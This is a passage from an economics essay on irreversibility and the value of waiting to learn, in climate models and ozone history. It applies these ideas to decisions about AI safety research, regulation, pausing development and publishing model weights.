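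Ending the emissions now would avoid harm worth $2.5 billion, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the harm rises to $30 is nevertheless better. It reduces the expected cost of the policy by $1.330 billion, because the payment comes later and may never be necessary, and it adds $1.243 billion of expected harm. The advantage of waiting is $87 million, and it changes a good deal with the assumptions:

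| Pollutant decay per year | Possible harm per ton after ten years | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | $87 million |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | −$162 million |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | $506 million |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | $341 million |

Halving the decay rate reverses the advice in the first row, because each ton emitted then does harm for longer. Pindyck considers 2 percent low for acid in lakes but high for greenhouse gases, for which he puts the consensus rate closer to 0.5 percent.

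In the last two rows, a wider range of possible harm with the same average makes waiting more attractive, even though the worst case is worse. A society that waits will still adopt the policy if the harm turns out to be high. Waiting lets it avoid spending $2 billion if the harm turns out to be low, and this benefit is larger when the good outcome is better. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", after Ben Bernanke's similar result about investment.

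The principle depends on harm rising in proportion to the stock of pollution, which is doubtful for the climate. *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (Pindyck 2020) uses a curve on which harm rises faster than temperature. Warming that is certain to be 2 °C costs 4 percent of GDP, while a one-in-four chance of 8 °C, and otherwise none, has the same expected warming but costs 10 percent on average. On a curve like this, a wider range of possible temperatures increases the expected harm, which is a reason to cut emissions sooner.

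The best time to adopt the policy also depends on how much of its cost is sunk. Pindyck's 2001 paper models a government that can abandon the policy after ten years and recover part of the cost. With the numbers in the first row of the table, adopting the policy at once becomes the better choice if the government can recover more than about three quarters of the cost.

In the 2020 paper, Pindyck illustrates the two irreversibilities with a choice between doing nothing and spending 6 percent of GDP to cut emissions by 80 percent. The choice recurs 40 years later, when it is known whether carbon dioxide does any damage. If half of the early emissions have left the atmosphere by then, early cuts save 4.5 percent of GDP on average, so waiting is better. If all of them remain, early cuts save 7.5 percent and are worth making. In each case, a planner who never expected to learn anything would make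 the same first choice, so the example shows the effect of carbon dioxide's persistence rather than the option to learn. Pindyck concludes that the net effect of the two irreversibilities on real climate policy is ambiguous.

### Which effect is stronger in climate models

According to Fisher, Charles Kolstad was the first to analyze both irreversibilities together, in a two-period model published in 1996. In this model, the prospect of better information can raise or lower early emissions, depending on how fast the pollutant decays, how fast the equipment for cutting emissions wears out, and how much damage people expect.

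In a second paper that year, Kolstad added learning to a version of DICE, the climate-economy model that Yohe also used. Sunk capital significantly reduced early investment in emission cuts, while the irreversibility of emissions had no significant effect. A planner who has cut too little can compensate by cutting more later, and in none of Kolstad's scenarios would the planner have wanted emissions below zero, so being unable to withdraw carbon dioxide was never a constraint. Ulph and Ulph's theoretical work points to the same limit on when the irreversibility of emissions matters.

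Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, also find that sunk capital has the stronger effect. In their two-period model, a decision-maker divides resources in each period between consumption and equipment for cutting emissions, and learns before the second period whether a dangerous change in the climate has occurred and how much damage it will do. Early investment falls as the equipment becomes harder to convert back into consumption, and rises as greenhouse gases become more persistent. It rises further if a larger stock of gases makes the dangerous change more likely, which Kolstad had not assumed. In the numerical version, the effect of making equipment harder to convert was larger than either of the other two.

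The same two economists, Narain and Fisher, had earlier found the reverse in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999). In its many-period model, sunk capital leaves investment unchanged and persistent gases increase it. One reason for the difference is that the planner in this model cannot act on new information. The only uncertain event is a catastrophe that permanently reduces well-being to zero, so the planner never discovers that the equipment was unnecessary and never regrets buying it.

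The effect of sunk capital also depends on how it is defined. Kolstad treats equipment as sunk if it wears out slowly, whereas Narain and Fisher treat it as sunk if nobody can turn it back into consumption. In Narain and Fisher's many-period model, that restriction makes no difference, because a planner who keeps replacing worn-out equipment doesn't want to turn any back. With only two periods, a planner who gets good news before the last one would presumably want to consume the equipment, so the restriction makes the planner worse off. Under Kolstad's definition, investment can fall even in the many-period model, because durable equipment needs replacing less often.

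The lack of learning cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier version of the paper, Narain and Fisher's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (1998), included simulations in which the planner does learn, and persistent gases still had the stronger effect. Two economists obtained opposite rankings within five years by changing the structure of a model, so neither ranking is firm evidence about the real climate.

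Fisher and Le (2014) later argued in *Reflections on Climate Policy* that models of this type miss the most important difference between the two irreversibilities, which is that an unnecessary investment in clean energy ties up resources for a few decades at most, while warming lasts for centuries or millennia. They add that energy investment is a long series of separate decisions, and that a new coal plant is as much a sunk cost as a field of solar panels.

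How much those extra centuries matter depends on the discount rate. In Pindyck's 2001 model, the harm from a ton of pollution is proportional to $1/(r+\delta)$, where $r$ is the discount rate and $\delta$ the decay rate. A permanent pollutant does 1.5 times as much harm as one that decays by 2 percent a year if the discount rate is 4 percent, and three times as much if it is 1 percent. Fisher and Le favor a very low discount rate, and their argument is much weaker without one.

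### Epstein's condition

Larry Epstein had published a more general test in 1980. Let $x$ be the first choice, $y$ the second and $z_i$ the possible states of the world. The vector $\xi$ contains the probabilities that the decision maker gives to those states after hearing the news. The best expected result from then on is

$$J(x,\xi) = \max_{y \in C(x)} \sum_i \xi_i\, B(x,y,z_i),$$

where $B$ is the benefit in the second period and $C(x)$ is the set of later choices that $x$ leaves open. The slope $J_x$ measures how much a slightly larger first step is worth at that stage. Let $x^*$ be the best first step if the news will be more informative and $x^{**}$ the best one if it will be less so. As Narain and colleagues state the condition, for a $J$ that is concave and differentiable in $x$:

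- If $J_x$ is concave in $\xi$, then $x^* \le x^{**}$.
- If $J_x$ is convex in $\xi$, then $x^* \ge x^{**}$.

More informative news moves people's beliefs further from where they started, in either direction, without changing the average belief. If the value of a larger first step is a concave function of those beliefs (its curve bends downward), this spread lowers the average value, and the decision maker should take a smaller first step. If the function is convex (its curve bends upward), the decision maker should take a larger one. If it is a straight line, better news later has no effect on the first step.

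In the valley example, let $x$ be the share of the valley that the government dams at the start, and $p$ its later estimate of the probability that the valley is valuable. If $p$ ends up below 0.6, the government will dam the rest anyway, and having started early makes no difference to the second period. Above 0.6 it regrets what it has built, so

$$J_x = \min(0,\ 60 - 100p).$$

This curve is flat and then slopes downward. Because it is concave, the prospect of news is a reason to build less. Without news, $p$ stays at 0.5 and $J_x$ is 0. With perfect news, $p$ becomes 0 or 1 and $J_x$ becomes 0 or −40, which averages −20. The difference of 20 is the quasi-option value again, this time as a cost of building.

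The value of equipment for cutting emissions can follow a curve of the same shape. If the danger looks small, a unit the government already owns is worth only the little harm it prevents. If the danger looks great, owning the unit saves no more than its purchase price, because the government could buy one then. This assumes that equipment bought later costs the same and works as well as equipment bought earlier.

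Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it is inconclusive when $J_x$ is neither concave nor convex. Even when it applies, expecting to learn more can either raise or lower the best initial investment. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm chooses its machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If the firm expects news about the price, it should buy less machinery when workers can easily replace machines and more when they cannot. Narain and colleagues argue that economists have been too quick to conclude from such cases that the irreversibility effect is rare. In a later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005), they accept that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

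### What early action on AI makes irreversible

The table below applies the same questions to the four kinds of early action on AI and to waiting. The entries are applications of the theory, not research findings.

| Policy | What is sunk | What a government can undo | What harm could be permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Salaries and computing time already used | Future funding; published results and trained researchers keep some value if the danger never comes | Misuse of a published method that also helps people build dangerous systems |
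| Public capacity | Hiring, training and laboratory equipment | Budgets and assignments; staff can test other technologies | Leaks of company secrets that officials have collected |
| Binding rules | Companies' spending on compliance | The text of the law, if legislators can agree to change it | Loss of products and companies that never got started |
| Slower development | Benefits lost during the delay | The restriction itself | Deaths that an earlier medical discovery would have prevented |
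| Waiting | Nothing at first | The decision to wait, until the harm occurs | Copies of a dangerous model in circulation, or the losses from a catastrophe |

A measure's total cost is a poor guide to how much of that cost is sunk. If good news about the risk arrives one year into a five-year research program, a government that can cancel the program keeps four fifths of the budget. It also keeps the publications, and the researchers can work on the reliability of ordinary software. The sunk-cost argument for waiting is therefore weak against research and only somewhat stronger against public capacity.

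The option argument has more force against statutes. Companies pay much of the cost of complying at the start, in new procedures and staff, and they cannot recover it if the legislature changes its mind. A badly designed statute may also stay in force after evidence shows that it works badly. Companies that have paid to comply may defend it because it keeps out competitors that have not. Opponents of AI bills therefore have some justification for using the option argument, although an expiry date in the law would weaken that argument.

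Slower development may cause greater losses than the other three measures together, but most of the loss builds up gradually. A government that lifts a restriction after a year loses a year of benefits but avoids further losses. Only the possible loss before the news arrives counts as sunk, so the sunk-cost argument is stronger against a fixed ten-year pause than against one that the government reviews every six months. Some of the loss is still permanent, because people who die for lack of a treatment don't benefit when research resumes.

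In AI, the closest counterpart to emissions is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Nobody can recall the published copies, whereas a company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off. The accumulated-harm argument for early action is therefore stronger for publication than for controlled use.

A sudden catastrophe resembles the one in Narain and Fisher's 1999 model, where the disaster itself is the first news of the danger. Waiting then has no option value, because the news arrives too late to act on.

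An early measure's effect on the later response also matters, as it does for Epstein's firm. In the first worked example, the early program replaces the crash program, so the prospect of news reduces its advantage over waiting. The testing office makes a later crash program work better, raising $r$ from 0.3 to 0.8. The office saves 3 without news and 5 with news, before subtracting its own cost of 0.5. A government that expects to learn more therefore has less reason to run the early program and more reason to open the office.

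## When future learning leaves today's choice unchanged

The early AI program and the testing office both change the value of a later crash program. Webster, whose report on the "wait to learn" argument became a journal article in 2002, showed that expecting to learn can alter today's decision only if that decision changes the marginal costs or damages of later ones. If today's decision has no such effect, a planner who will know everything in ten years should take the same first step as one who will never learn anything more.

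### A condition on later costs

Let $x_1$ be emissions in the first period, $x_2$ emissions in the second, and $\theta$ the unknown severity of the damage. The second-period cost $C_2$ includes both the damage and the expense of cutting emissions. Webster's condition is

$$\text{if}\quad \frac{\partial^2 C_2}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = 0, \quad\text{then}\quad x_1^L = x_1^N,$$

where $x_1^L$ is the best first step for a planner who learns $\theta$ before choosing $x_2$, and $x_1^N$ is the best first step for one who never learns it. The cross-derivative measures how far an extra ton emitted now changes the cost of an extra ton emitted later.

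If the cross-derivative is always zero, $C_2$ is the sum of a part that depends on the first step and a part that depends on the second, $g(x_1,\theta) + h(x_2,\theta)$. The expected second-period cost is then $E[g] + E[\min h]$ with learning and $E[g] + \min E[h]$ without it. The difference between these doesn't depend on $x_1$, so the same first step is best in both cases.

Early emissions may still do great harm later. That harm is in $g$, and the planner should count all of it. The value of information, which is the difference between the two sums, may also be large. But it is the same after every first step, so the quasi-option value is zero.

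Suppose, for example, that emissions can never be removed and that each ton does $\theta$ of harm in the second period, regardless of how much is already in the air. The planner should cut early emissions until avoiding the next ton would cost $E[\theta]$, whether or not more information about $\theta$ will arrive later, so irreversibility alone is no reason to hurry or to wait.

The condition assumes that the first step leaves the same later choices open. The dam in the earlier valley example violates this assumption because building it removes the option to preserve the valley. Losing an option is an extreme form of link between the first step and later choices, equivalent to giving that option an infinite later cost.

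### A test in the MIT climate model

Webster looked for the effect in MIT's Integrated Global System Model, which joins a twelve-region model of the world economy to a simplified atmosphere and ocean. The full model was too slow for the thousands of runs that the problem needed, so Webster fitted simpler equations that reproduced its results to within about 1 percent. In these runs, the industrialized countries choose a limit on the growth of their emissions for 2010 to 2019, and choose again for 2020 to 2100. Three quantities are uncertain, and each has only two possible values:

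| Uncertain quantity | Favorable value (80%) | Unfavorable value (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 2.5 °C | 4.5 °C |
| Mixing of heat and carbon into the deep ocean | 2.5 cm²/s | 0.5 cm²/s |
| Damage coefficient | 0.02% | 0.16% |

In one version the planner learns all three values before 2020, and in the other it learns nothing. With learning, there is an 80 percent chance that the planner finds the damage milder than expected and allows more emissions in the second step, and a 14 percent chance that it finds the damage worse and cuts emissions more. In the remaining 6 percent of cases, it does what it would have done without learning. In both versions, the first step is to impose no controls.

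That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Having no controls is one end of the permitted range, so the result wouldn't show whether learning pushed the planner toward still higher emissions. Webster therefore varied the odds. Both planners still chose no controls even when the probability of the high damage coefficient was 1, with the other odds unchanged.

A difference appeared only when Webster raised the probabilities of high climate sensitivity and slow ocean mixing to 85 percent each and set the probability of high damage between 95 and 97.5 percent. In that range, the planner who expects to learn cuts emissions more. If the three quantities are independent, the worst combination then has a probability of roughly 70 percent, compared with 0.8 percent in the original table. Webster also tried a first period of forty years, discount rates from 0 to 10 percent, and an ocean that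 was certain to mix slowly, and the first step was almost always the same with or without learning.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, had found a similar result and, like Kolstad, attributed it to the fact that nobody in the model wanted negative emissions. Webster attributes it to the models having hardly any links between periods. The MIT model has a few. Without early cuts, companies build carbon-emitting equipment they cannot easily move to other uses, and a warmer ocean absorbs less carbon. Both effects are small, and the damage function is almost a straight line over the range of concentrations that near-term policy can influence.

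The null result therefore describes the models, and Webster warns against applying it to the climate itself. Modelers leave out the links that scientists understand least, such as a threshold beyond which the circulation of the North Atlantic changes. Webster also concludes that the disagreement over whether to act now or wait to learn has little to do with learning. People favor delay if they expect mild damage and expensive cuts, and early cuts if they expect the opposite, and most would hold the same view if no new information were coming.

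### Adding a link through technology or politics

To see what a strong link would do, Webster modified the model so that early policy influences technology. Stricter limits in the first period lower the probability that cuts will be expensive in the second. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the strength of this effect, and at 1 the early policy completely determines that probability.

At a setting of 0.9, with the original odds for the climate and the ocean, the two planners choose the same first step when the probability of high damage is low, but differ over wide ranges of higher probabilities. At moderate probabilities, the planner who expects to learn cuts more, because developing cheaper technology is worthwhile if the planner can stop after good news. At high probabilities, the planner who expects to learn cuts less, because the expense may turn out to be unnecessary, while a planner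 who will never learn has to prepare for severe damage in any case.

Webster calls this a crude representation of technical change, and economists disagree about how much climate policy speeds up invention. The example shows that a link can matter, but it doesn't measure the size of the real one. Ha-Duong also found a sizable effect in a model where changing course is costly. In that model, the option value of starting cuts early was about half their opportunity cost, which is the extra expected cost of the early path over the delayed one.

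Politics can also link today's choice to later ones. Webster (2008), in *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods*, observes that governments seldom change a policy by much at once. Most climate models let a planner go from no controls to drastic ones as soon as bad news arrives. If policy in 2030 can differ only so much from policy in 2010, larger near-term cuts become worthwhile because they make a drastic policy possible later.

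### Which way learning pushes

A small model of accumulating emissions can show when learning favors more caution and when it favors less. (Webster's own algebraic example with a link is a poor guide, because its formula for the best first step gives a maximum of cost rather than a minimum.) Let the costs in the two periods be

$$C_1 = \tfrac12(B_1-x_1)^2, \qquad C_2 = \tfrac12(B_2-x_2)^2 + \tfrac12\,\theta\,(x_1+x_2)^2, \qquad x_2 \ge 0.$$

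$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the economy's emissions without climate policy, and cutting below them is increasingly expensive. Damage rises with the square of total emissions, so the cross-derivative is $\theta$ and the two periods are linked. The planner cannot remove carbon from the air, so $x_2$ cannot be negative.

Suppose that by the second period the planner expects $\theta$ to be $m$ on average. The best second step is $(B_2 - m x_1)/(1+m)$, or zero if that number is negative. An extra unit of early emissions then raises the second-period cost by

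$$M(m) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{m}{1+m}\,(B_2+x_1) & \text{if } x_2 > 0,\\[2ex] m\,x_1 & \text{if } x_2 = 0.\end{cases}$$

At the best first step, $B_1 - x_1$, the cost of cutting one more unit now, equals the average of $M$.

Suppose $B_1 = B_2 = 1$ and $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Without learning, $m$ stays at 1, so the best first step solves $1 - x_1 = \tfrac12(1+x_1)$, which gives $x_1 = 1/3$. With learning, $m$ becomes 0 or 2, so the fraction $m/(1+m)$ becomes 0 or 2/3, which averages 1/3. The equation becomes $1 - x_1 = \tfrac13(1+x_1)$, and $x_1$ rises to 1/2. The planner who expects to learn can emit more at first because it will stop emitting after bad news, and each early ton does less harm when fewer tons follow it.

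Now keep $B_1$ at 1, let $B_2$ be only 0.4, and make $\theta$ equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8. A planner who never learns chooses $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0$. It would actually like $x_2$ to be −0.05, so the ban on negative emissions already binds. With learning, bad news cannot reduce later emissions any further, but good news raises them to about 0.25, which makes every early ton somewhat more harmful. The best first step solves

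$$1 - x_1 = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac16\,(0.4+x_1) + \tfrac12\cdot 1.8\,x_1,$$

so $x_1$ falls to about 0.487. The effect is small, but its direction has reversed.

This is an instance of a general condition that Ulph and Ulph derived in 1997. If irreversibility binds even without learning, the prospect of learning should reduce early emissions. In the small model, when a planner without news would emit nothing later, news can only raise later emissions, so it can only raise the expected harm from an early ton.

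The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the same odds, irreversibility binds without learning when $B_2$ is below 0.5, yet learning still reduces early emissions up to a $B_2$ of about 0.56 and raises them above that. If $B_2$ is below 0.1, the planner emits nothing in the second period whatever it learns, so learning has no effect on early emissions even though the periods are linked.

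Ulph and Ulph needed a new condition because, as they proved, even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's. As $m$ rises, $M$ follows a concave curve until later emissions reach zero, then bends sharply upward into a steeper straight line, so it is neither concave nor convex overall. Their condition does not show that early caution is usually right. Ha-Duong reports that when Ulph and Ulph put numbers into a climate model, current cuts should be lower for most values if better information may come.

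Aversion to risk can also link the periods. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models people who consume something that may later prove toxic, with harm proportional to the amount they have consumed. A given loss hurts more when people have less, so early consumption makes later risks harder to bear. Expecting to learn more then has two opposite effects. It favors postponing sacrifices until people know how large they need to be, but postponing leaves them with more risk later, which is a reason to be careful now.

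Gollier and colleagues find that caution wins if prudence is more than twice as large as absolute risk aversion. Prudence here measures how strongly people increase their savings when their future income becomes riskier. For the common utility functions with constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$, and with $c$ for consumption, the condition is

$$\frac{\gamma+1}{c} > \frac{2\gamma}{c}, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma < 1.$$

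Economists often use values of 1 or more, and above 1, expecting to learn more later favors higher early consumption. Narain and colleagues object that this condition, like Epstein's, is sufficient but not necessary, so expecting to learn may still favor caution in a case that doesn't meet it.

### When most outcomes are mild and a few are terrible

Webster explains the direction of the effect by what the planner will regret after learning how severe the damage is. The planner will regret spending so much on early cuts if the damage is mild, or cutting so little if it is severe. Unlike the minimax-regret rule, Webster weights each regret by its probability.

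Suppose damage will probably be mild but has a small chance of being terrible. Expected damage is then fairly close to the mild case, so learning that damage is mild changes little, while learning that it is terrible leaves the planner with a large regret. In this situation, which Webster calls the precautionary case, expecting to learn leads to stricter early policy. In the reverse situation, which Webster calls the sunk-cost case, the planner expects severe damage but sees a small chance that it will be mild. The main regret is then wasted spending, and expecting to learn leads to weaker early policy.

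The small emissions model mostly supports this account, with an important exception. In every row of the table below, $B_1$ is 1 and $\theta$ has a mean of 1, so rows with the same $B_2$ differ only because of the shape of the distribution of $\theta$.

| $B_2$ | Possible values of $\theta$ | Best $x_1$ without learning | Best $x_1$ with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 or 1.8, equally likely | 0.433 | 0.475 |
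| 0.7 | 0.1 (10%) or 1.1 (90%) | 0.433 | 0.448 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 (90%) or 5.5 (10%) | 0.433 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.5 (90%) or 5.5 (10%) | 0.333 | 0.378 |

With $B_2$ at 0.7, learning reduces early emissions only when there is a small chance of terrible damage, as Webster's account predicts. With $B_2$ at 1 and the same skewed odds, learning increases them. A planner who never learns intends to emit 0.13 in the second period when $B_2$ is 0.7, and 0.33 when it is 1. After bad news, a planner can cancel only those planned emissions, so there is much more room to correct a mistake when $B_2$ is 1. A skewed risk is therefore a reason for extra caution mainly when a late response can't do much.

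Other ways of responding late weaken the case for caution. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2007), in *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning*, add adaptation to a climate model and find that it loosens the irreversibility constraint. After bad news, a country can build sea walls as well as cut emissions.

### Safety work that lasts beyond one model

For AI, Webster's condition separates safety work that changes the cost of making later models safe from work that doesn't, though the two look alike in a budget. Suppose a company pays testers to find and block harmful answers from one chatbot, and has to start again from nothing with the next. The work may be well worth the money for the harm it prevents this year. But it doesn't change the cost of making later models safe, so the prospect of knowing more next year is no argument against it. Its supporters also can't claim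 that it keeps options open, so they have to defend it by its present benefits.

Trained researchers, reusable tools and reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities can make later safety work cheaper. When they do, early and later work are complements in Webster's terms, meaning that more of one lowers the unit cost of the other. How much of today's safety work carries over to later models is an empirical question, and it matters more here than how soon the uncertainty will end.

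The value of such tools depends on how likely the later model is to be dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model will be dangerous with probability $p$ and will then cause a loss of 20 unless its developer applies a fix beforehand. The fix costs 6 if nobody has prepared, and 3 if the tools and trained people already exist. The table gives the most worth paying in advance for those tools and people.

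| Probability of danger | Value of the tools if no news will come | Value if news will come before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 |

If the chance that the model is dangerous is 10 percent, the expected loss is 2. A developer who will never learn more wouldn't pay even 3 for the fix, so the tools would go unused. A developer who will learn applies the fix only if the model is dangerous, so the tools save 3 one time in ten. At 50 percent, a developer who won't learn applies the fix anyway and always saves 3, while one who will learn saves it only half the time. The reversal resembles the one in Webster's example of technical change. Someone who thinks danger unlikely has more reason to pay for tools if they expect good evidence in time than if they expect none.

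Tools matter far more if a fix is impossible without them. Suppose that is the case, and that the probability of danger is 1 percent and the loss is 200, so the expected loss is still 2. If no news will come, the tools are again worth nothing, because nobody would spend 3 to avoid an expected loss of 2. If news will come in time, they are worth $0.01 \times (200-3) = 1.97$. This is an extreme form of Webster's precautionary case, in which the tools usually turn out to be unnecessary and their value comes from the 1 percent of cases where they prevent a disaster.

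If an AI catastrophe is possible but very unlikely, whether research can wait for warning signs depends on how well a late response would work, as in the first worked example. If a late response would fail without preparation, expecting a warning makes early preparation more valuable.

Slower development and binding rules can also change later costs. Once businesses depend on an AI system, restricting it is more expensive, just as carbon-emitting equipment makes later emissions cuts more expensive in the MIT model. A limit on early use could therefore make a later restriction cheaper. A pause on training new models is harder to justify this way, because it lowers the cost of later safety work only if people use the time to produce something that lasts, such as a better test.

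Measurement has a further advantage that Webster's model leaves out. His planner learns the extent of the damage just by waiting, at a fixed time and whatever anyone does. No one can count on this for a dangerous ability that shows up only under careful testing. A government that pays for the tests may then get the information itself as well as a cheaper way to respond to it. In the last example, that information raises the value of the tools from nothing to 1.97.

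## How long learning takes for climate and for AI

In the last example, the tools are worth paying for only if the developer learns of the danger before having to apply the fix. Most of the climate models described so far assume that the planner learns the truth in a set year, such as 2020 or 2035. Other economists have tried to calculate the date by asking how many years of temperature readings a planner would need. Their answers range from about nine years to thousands, mainly because the planner has to learn different things in each study.

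### Reading the climate through noisy weather

Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, use a simplified climate in which the temperature $T_t$, measured from its preindustrial level, follows

$$T_t = \beta_1 T_{t-1} + \beta_2 \log_2(M_t/M_B) + \nu_t.$$

$M_t/M_B$ is the concentration of greenhouse gases relative to its preindustrial level, and $\nu_t$ is random weather with a standard deviation of 0.11 °C. The feedback parameter $\beta_1$ is the share of one year's warmth that carries over into the next. If the concentration doubles and stays there, the temperature settles at the climate sensitivity, $\beta_2/(1-\beta_1)$.

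The planner knows that $\beta_2$ is about 0.97 but is unsure of $\beta_1$, with a best guess of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The best guess implies a sensitivity of 2.8 °C. One standard deviation lower gives 2.0 °C, one higher gives 4.4 °C, and two higher gives 10.7 °C. Ordinary uncertainty about the feedback therefore gives sensitivity a fat tail, meaning that the probability of very high values falls off more slowly than exponentially.

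Each year's reading makes the planner surer of $\beta_1$. If $S_0$ is the variance of its belief at the start and $S_n$ the variance after $n$ years, then

$$\frac{1}{S_n} = \frac{1}{S_0} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{T_t^2}{0.11^2}.$$

If the true sensitivity is 2.76 °C, the planner has to distinguish a $\beta_1$ of 0.65 from one of 0.77 to rule out 4.26 °C. To know the sensitivity to within 5 percent, it has to distinguish 0.65 from 0.667, which takes roughly fifteen times the precision ($1/S_n$), even at a lower level of confidence. In Kelly and Tan's simulations, the first task takes about 7 years and the second about 64.

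Ruling out the tail takes an average of 9 years at 99 percent confidence and 15 years at 99.9 percent, across all the sensitivities the planner considers possible. Adding a slow-warming ocean to the model lengthens this to between 16 and 24 years. Ruling out the tail is the quick part of the learning and also the part that matters most for policy. A planner who will never learn insures against the tail by initially emitting 38 percent less than one who is certain of the best guess. A planner who expects to learn emits only 19 percent less. If the sensitivity turns out to be 5 °C, this planner has emitted too much and makes up for it with slightly lower emissions until 2270. The correction works because the model has no tipping points, and Kelly and Tan expect that adding them would make early cuts larger.

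Earlier studies had found learning to be slow. Kelly and Tan cite a 1999 model by Kelly and Kolstad in which the planner needs about 90 years to learn the ocean's uncertain heat capacity. Leach (2007), in *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, makes both $\beta_1$ and the effect of carbon dioxide uncertain and finds that learning may take thousands of years. A strong immediate effect with little carry-over fits a record of steady warming about as well as a weak effect with a lot of carry-over, though the second implies more warming to come. Uncertainty about how fast the ocean takes up heat also slows learning, unless the planner can use a second kind of measurement, such as sea level.

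| What the planner has to learn | Study | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| That the sensitivity is not in the fat tail | Kelly and Tan | 9 to 15 years |
| The sensitivity to within 5 percent | Kelly and Tan | 80 to 85 years |
| The heat capacity of the ocean | Kelly and Kolstad | About 90 years |
| Carry-over and the effect of carbon dioxide together | Leach | Possibly thousands of years |

### The same range for 34 years

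Climate scientists have learned more slowly than Kelly and Tan's planner. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. In 2013 the IPCC still gave that range, with a probability of at least 66 percent (Sherwood and Forest, 2024, *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*). A 2020 assessment that combined all the main kinds of evidence narrowed the range to 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and the IPCC adopted roughly this range in 2021.

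Kelly and Tan start their simulations in 2005. With a true climate sensitivity of 2.76 °C, their simulated planner has a 95 percent range of 2.4 to 3.3 °C by 2015. This is far narrower than the IPCC's 2013 range, and the planner holds it with more confidence. The planner's task is easier because it knows exactly what is heating the planet and only has to separate that warming from the effects of weather. Scientists don't know how much aerosols (fine particles in the air, many of them from burning fuel) have cooled the planet, and they have almost no measurements of preindustrial aerosols. The effect of clouds also changes as different parts of the ocean warm. Sherwood and Forest therefore expect little benefit from measuring historical warming more accurately.

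The 2020 assessment narrowed the range using new evidence and a better method of combining evidence. High sensitivities were hard to reconcile with what researchers knew about physical processes, and they implied more warming since the last ice age than the geological record shows. Much of this knowledge came from funded research on clouds and ancient climates. If that research had stopped in 1979, we would have learned much less by 2020 from temperature measurements alone. Even a precise figure for the sensitivity would leave the risks from tipping points and the carbon cycle uncertain.

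### When evidence misleads

New evidence can also move beliefs away from the truth, which climate researchers call negative learning. Estimates of climate sensitivity may be a mild example. The IPCC raised the lower end of its range to 2 °C in 2007 and moved it back to 1.5 °C in 2013. A few years later, the combined evidence pointed to a lower end of 2.6 °C.

The ozone layer is a more serious case. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 16 percent of the world's ozone. It lowered that estimate to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. A government that followed these reports would have concluded that the danger was shrinking. Then in 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone over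 Antarctica in October had already fallen by about 30 percent.

According to *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014), no study had predicted the place or season of the ozone loss. The calculations left out reactions on the particles of very cold polar clouds. These reactions turn harmless chlorine compounds into a form that destroys ozone. Explorers had reported such clouds since about 1900, but nobody knew they mattered for ozone. In *Learning about ozone depletion*, Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008) argue that science is most likely to mislead governments when researchers combine a few observations with a simplified model of a complex system.

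A planner with a faulty model can become more confident while its estimate moves further from the truth. Suppose the true climate sensitivity is 4 °C and aerosols cancel a quarter of the heating from greenhouse gases. A planner who leaves out aerosols will estimate a sensitivity of about 3 °C and become surer of that figure with each further year of data. The comparison of the three decision trees assumed that information helps on average, which is true only when the decision maker interprets it correctly.

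The ozone warning came late, but governments could still act on it. They agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, while scientists were still debating the cause of the hole. The hole still opens every spring because the two most common CFCs last for 52 and 102 years in the atmosphere. Simulations suggest it would have become far worse without the agreement.

### Cutting emissions as an experiment

The planners in these studies learn from whatever temperatures their policies produce. A planner could also choose a policy partly for what it would reveal. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) use this idea to argue that even climate skeptics should want lower emissions. By skeptics they mean people who are unsure whether humans or natural causes are warming the planet, not people who are sure the causes are natural.

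If people are responsible, the warming in each period is $\beta c + \varepsilon$, where $c$ is emissions and $\varepsilon$ is weather, which can take any value between $-\bar\varepsilon$ and $\bar\varepsilon$ with equal probability. If the cause is natural, the warming is $\alpha + \varepsilon$ whatever people emit. The two explanations predict the same warming when $c = \alpha/\beta$. Van Wijnbergen and Willems assume that the present level of emissions is at this point, since otherwise the record would favor one side and a skeptic would have less reason to be unsure. The probability of learning the truth after one period is

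$$P = \frac{|\alpha - \beta c|}{2\bar\varepsilon},$$

up to a maximum of 1. An increase in emissions reveals as much as a cut of the same size. But a planner who increases them and finds that people are responsible cannot take the gas back, while one who cuts them and finds that the cause is natural can burn the fuel later.

Let $\theta$ be the skeptic's probability that people are responsible, and suppose one unit of fuel remains for two periods. With benefits that rise with the logarithm of emissions, the best first step $c_1$ satisfies

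$$\frac{1}{c_1} = \theta\beta + \frac{P\,(1-\theta)}{1-c_1} - P'(c_1)\,V,$$

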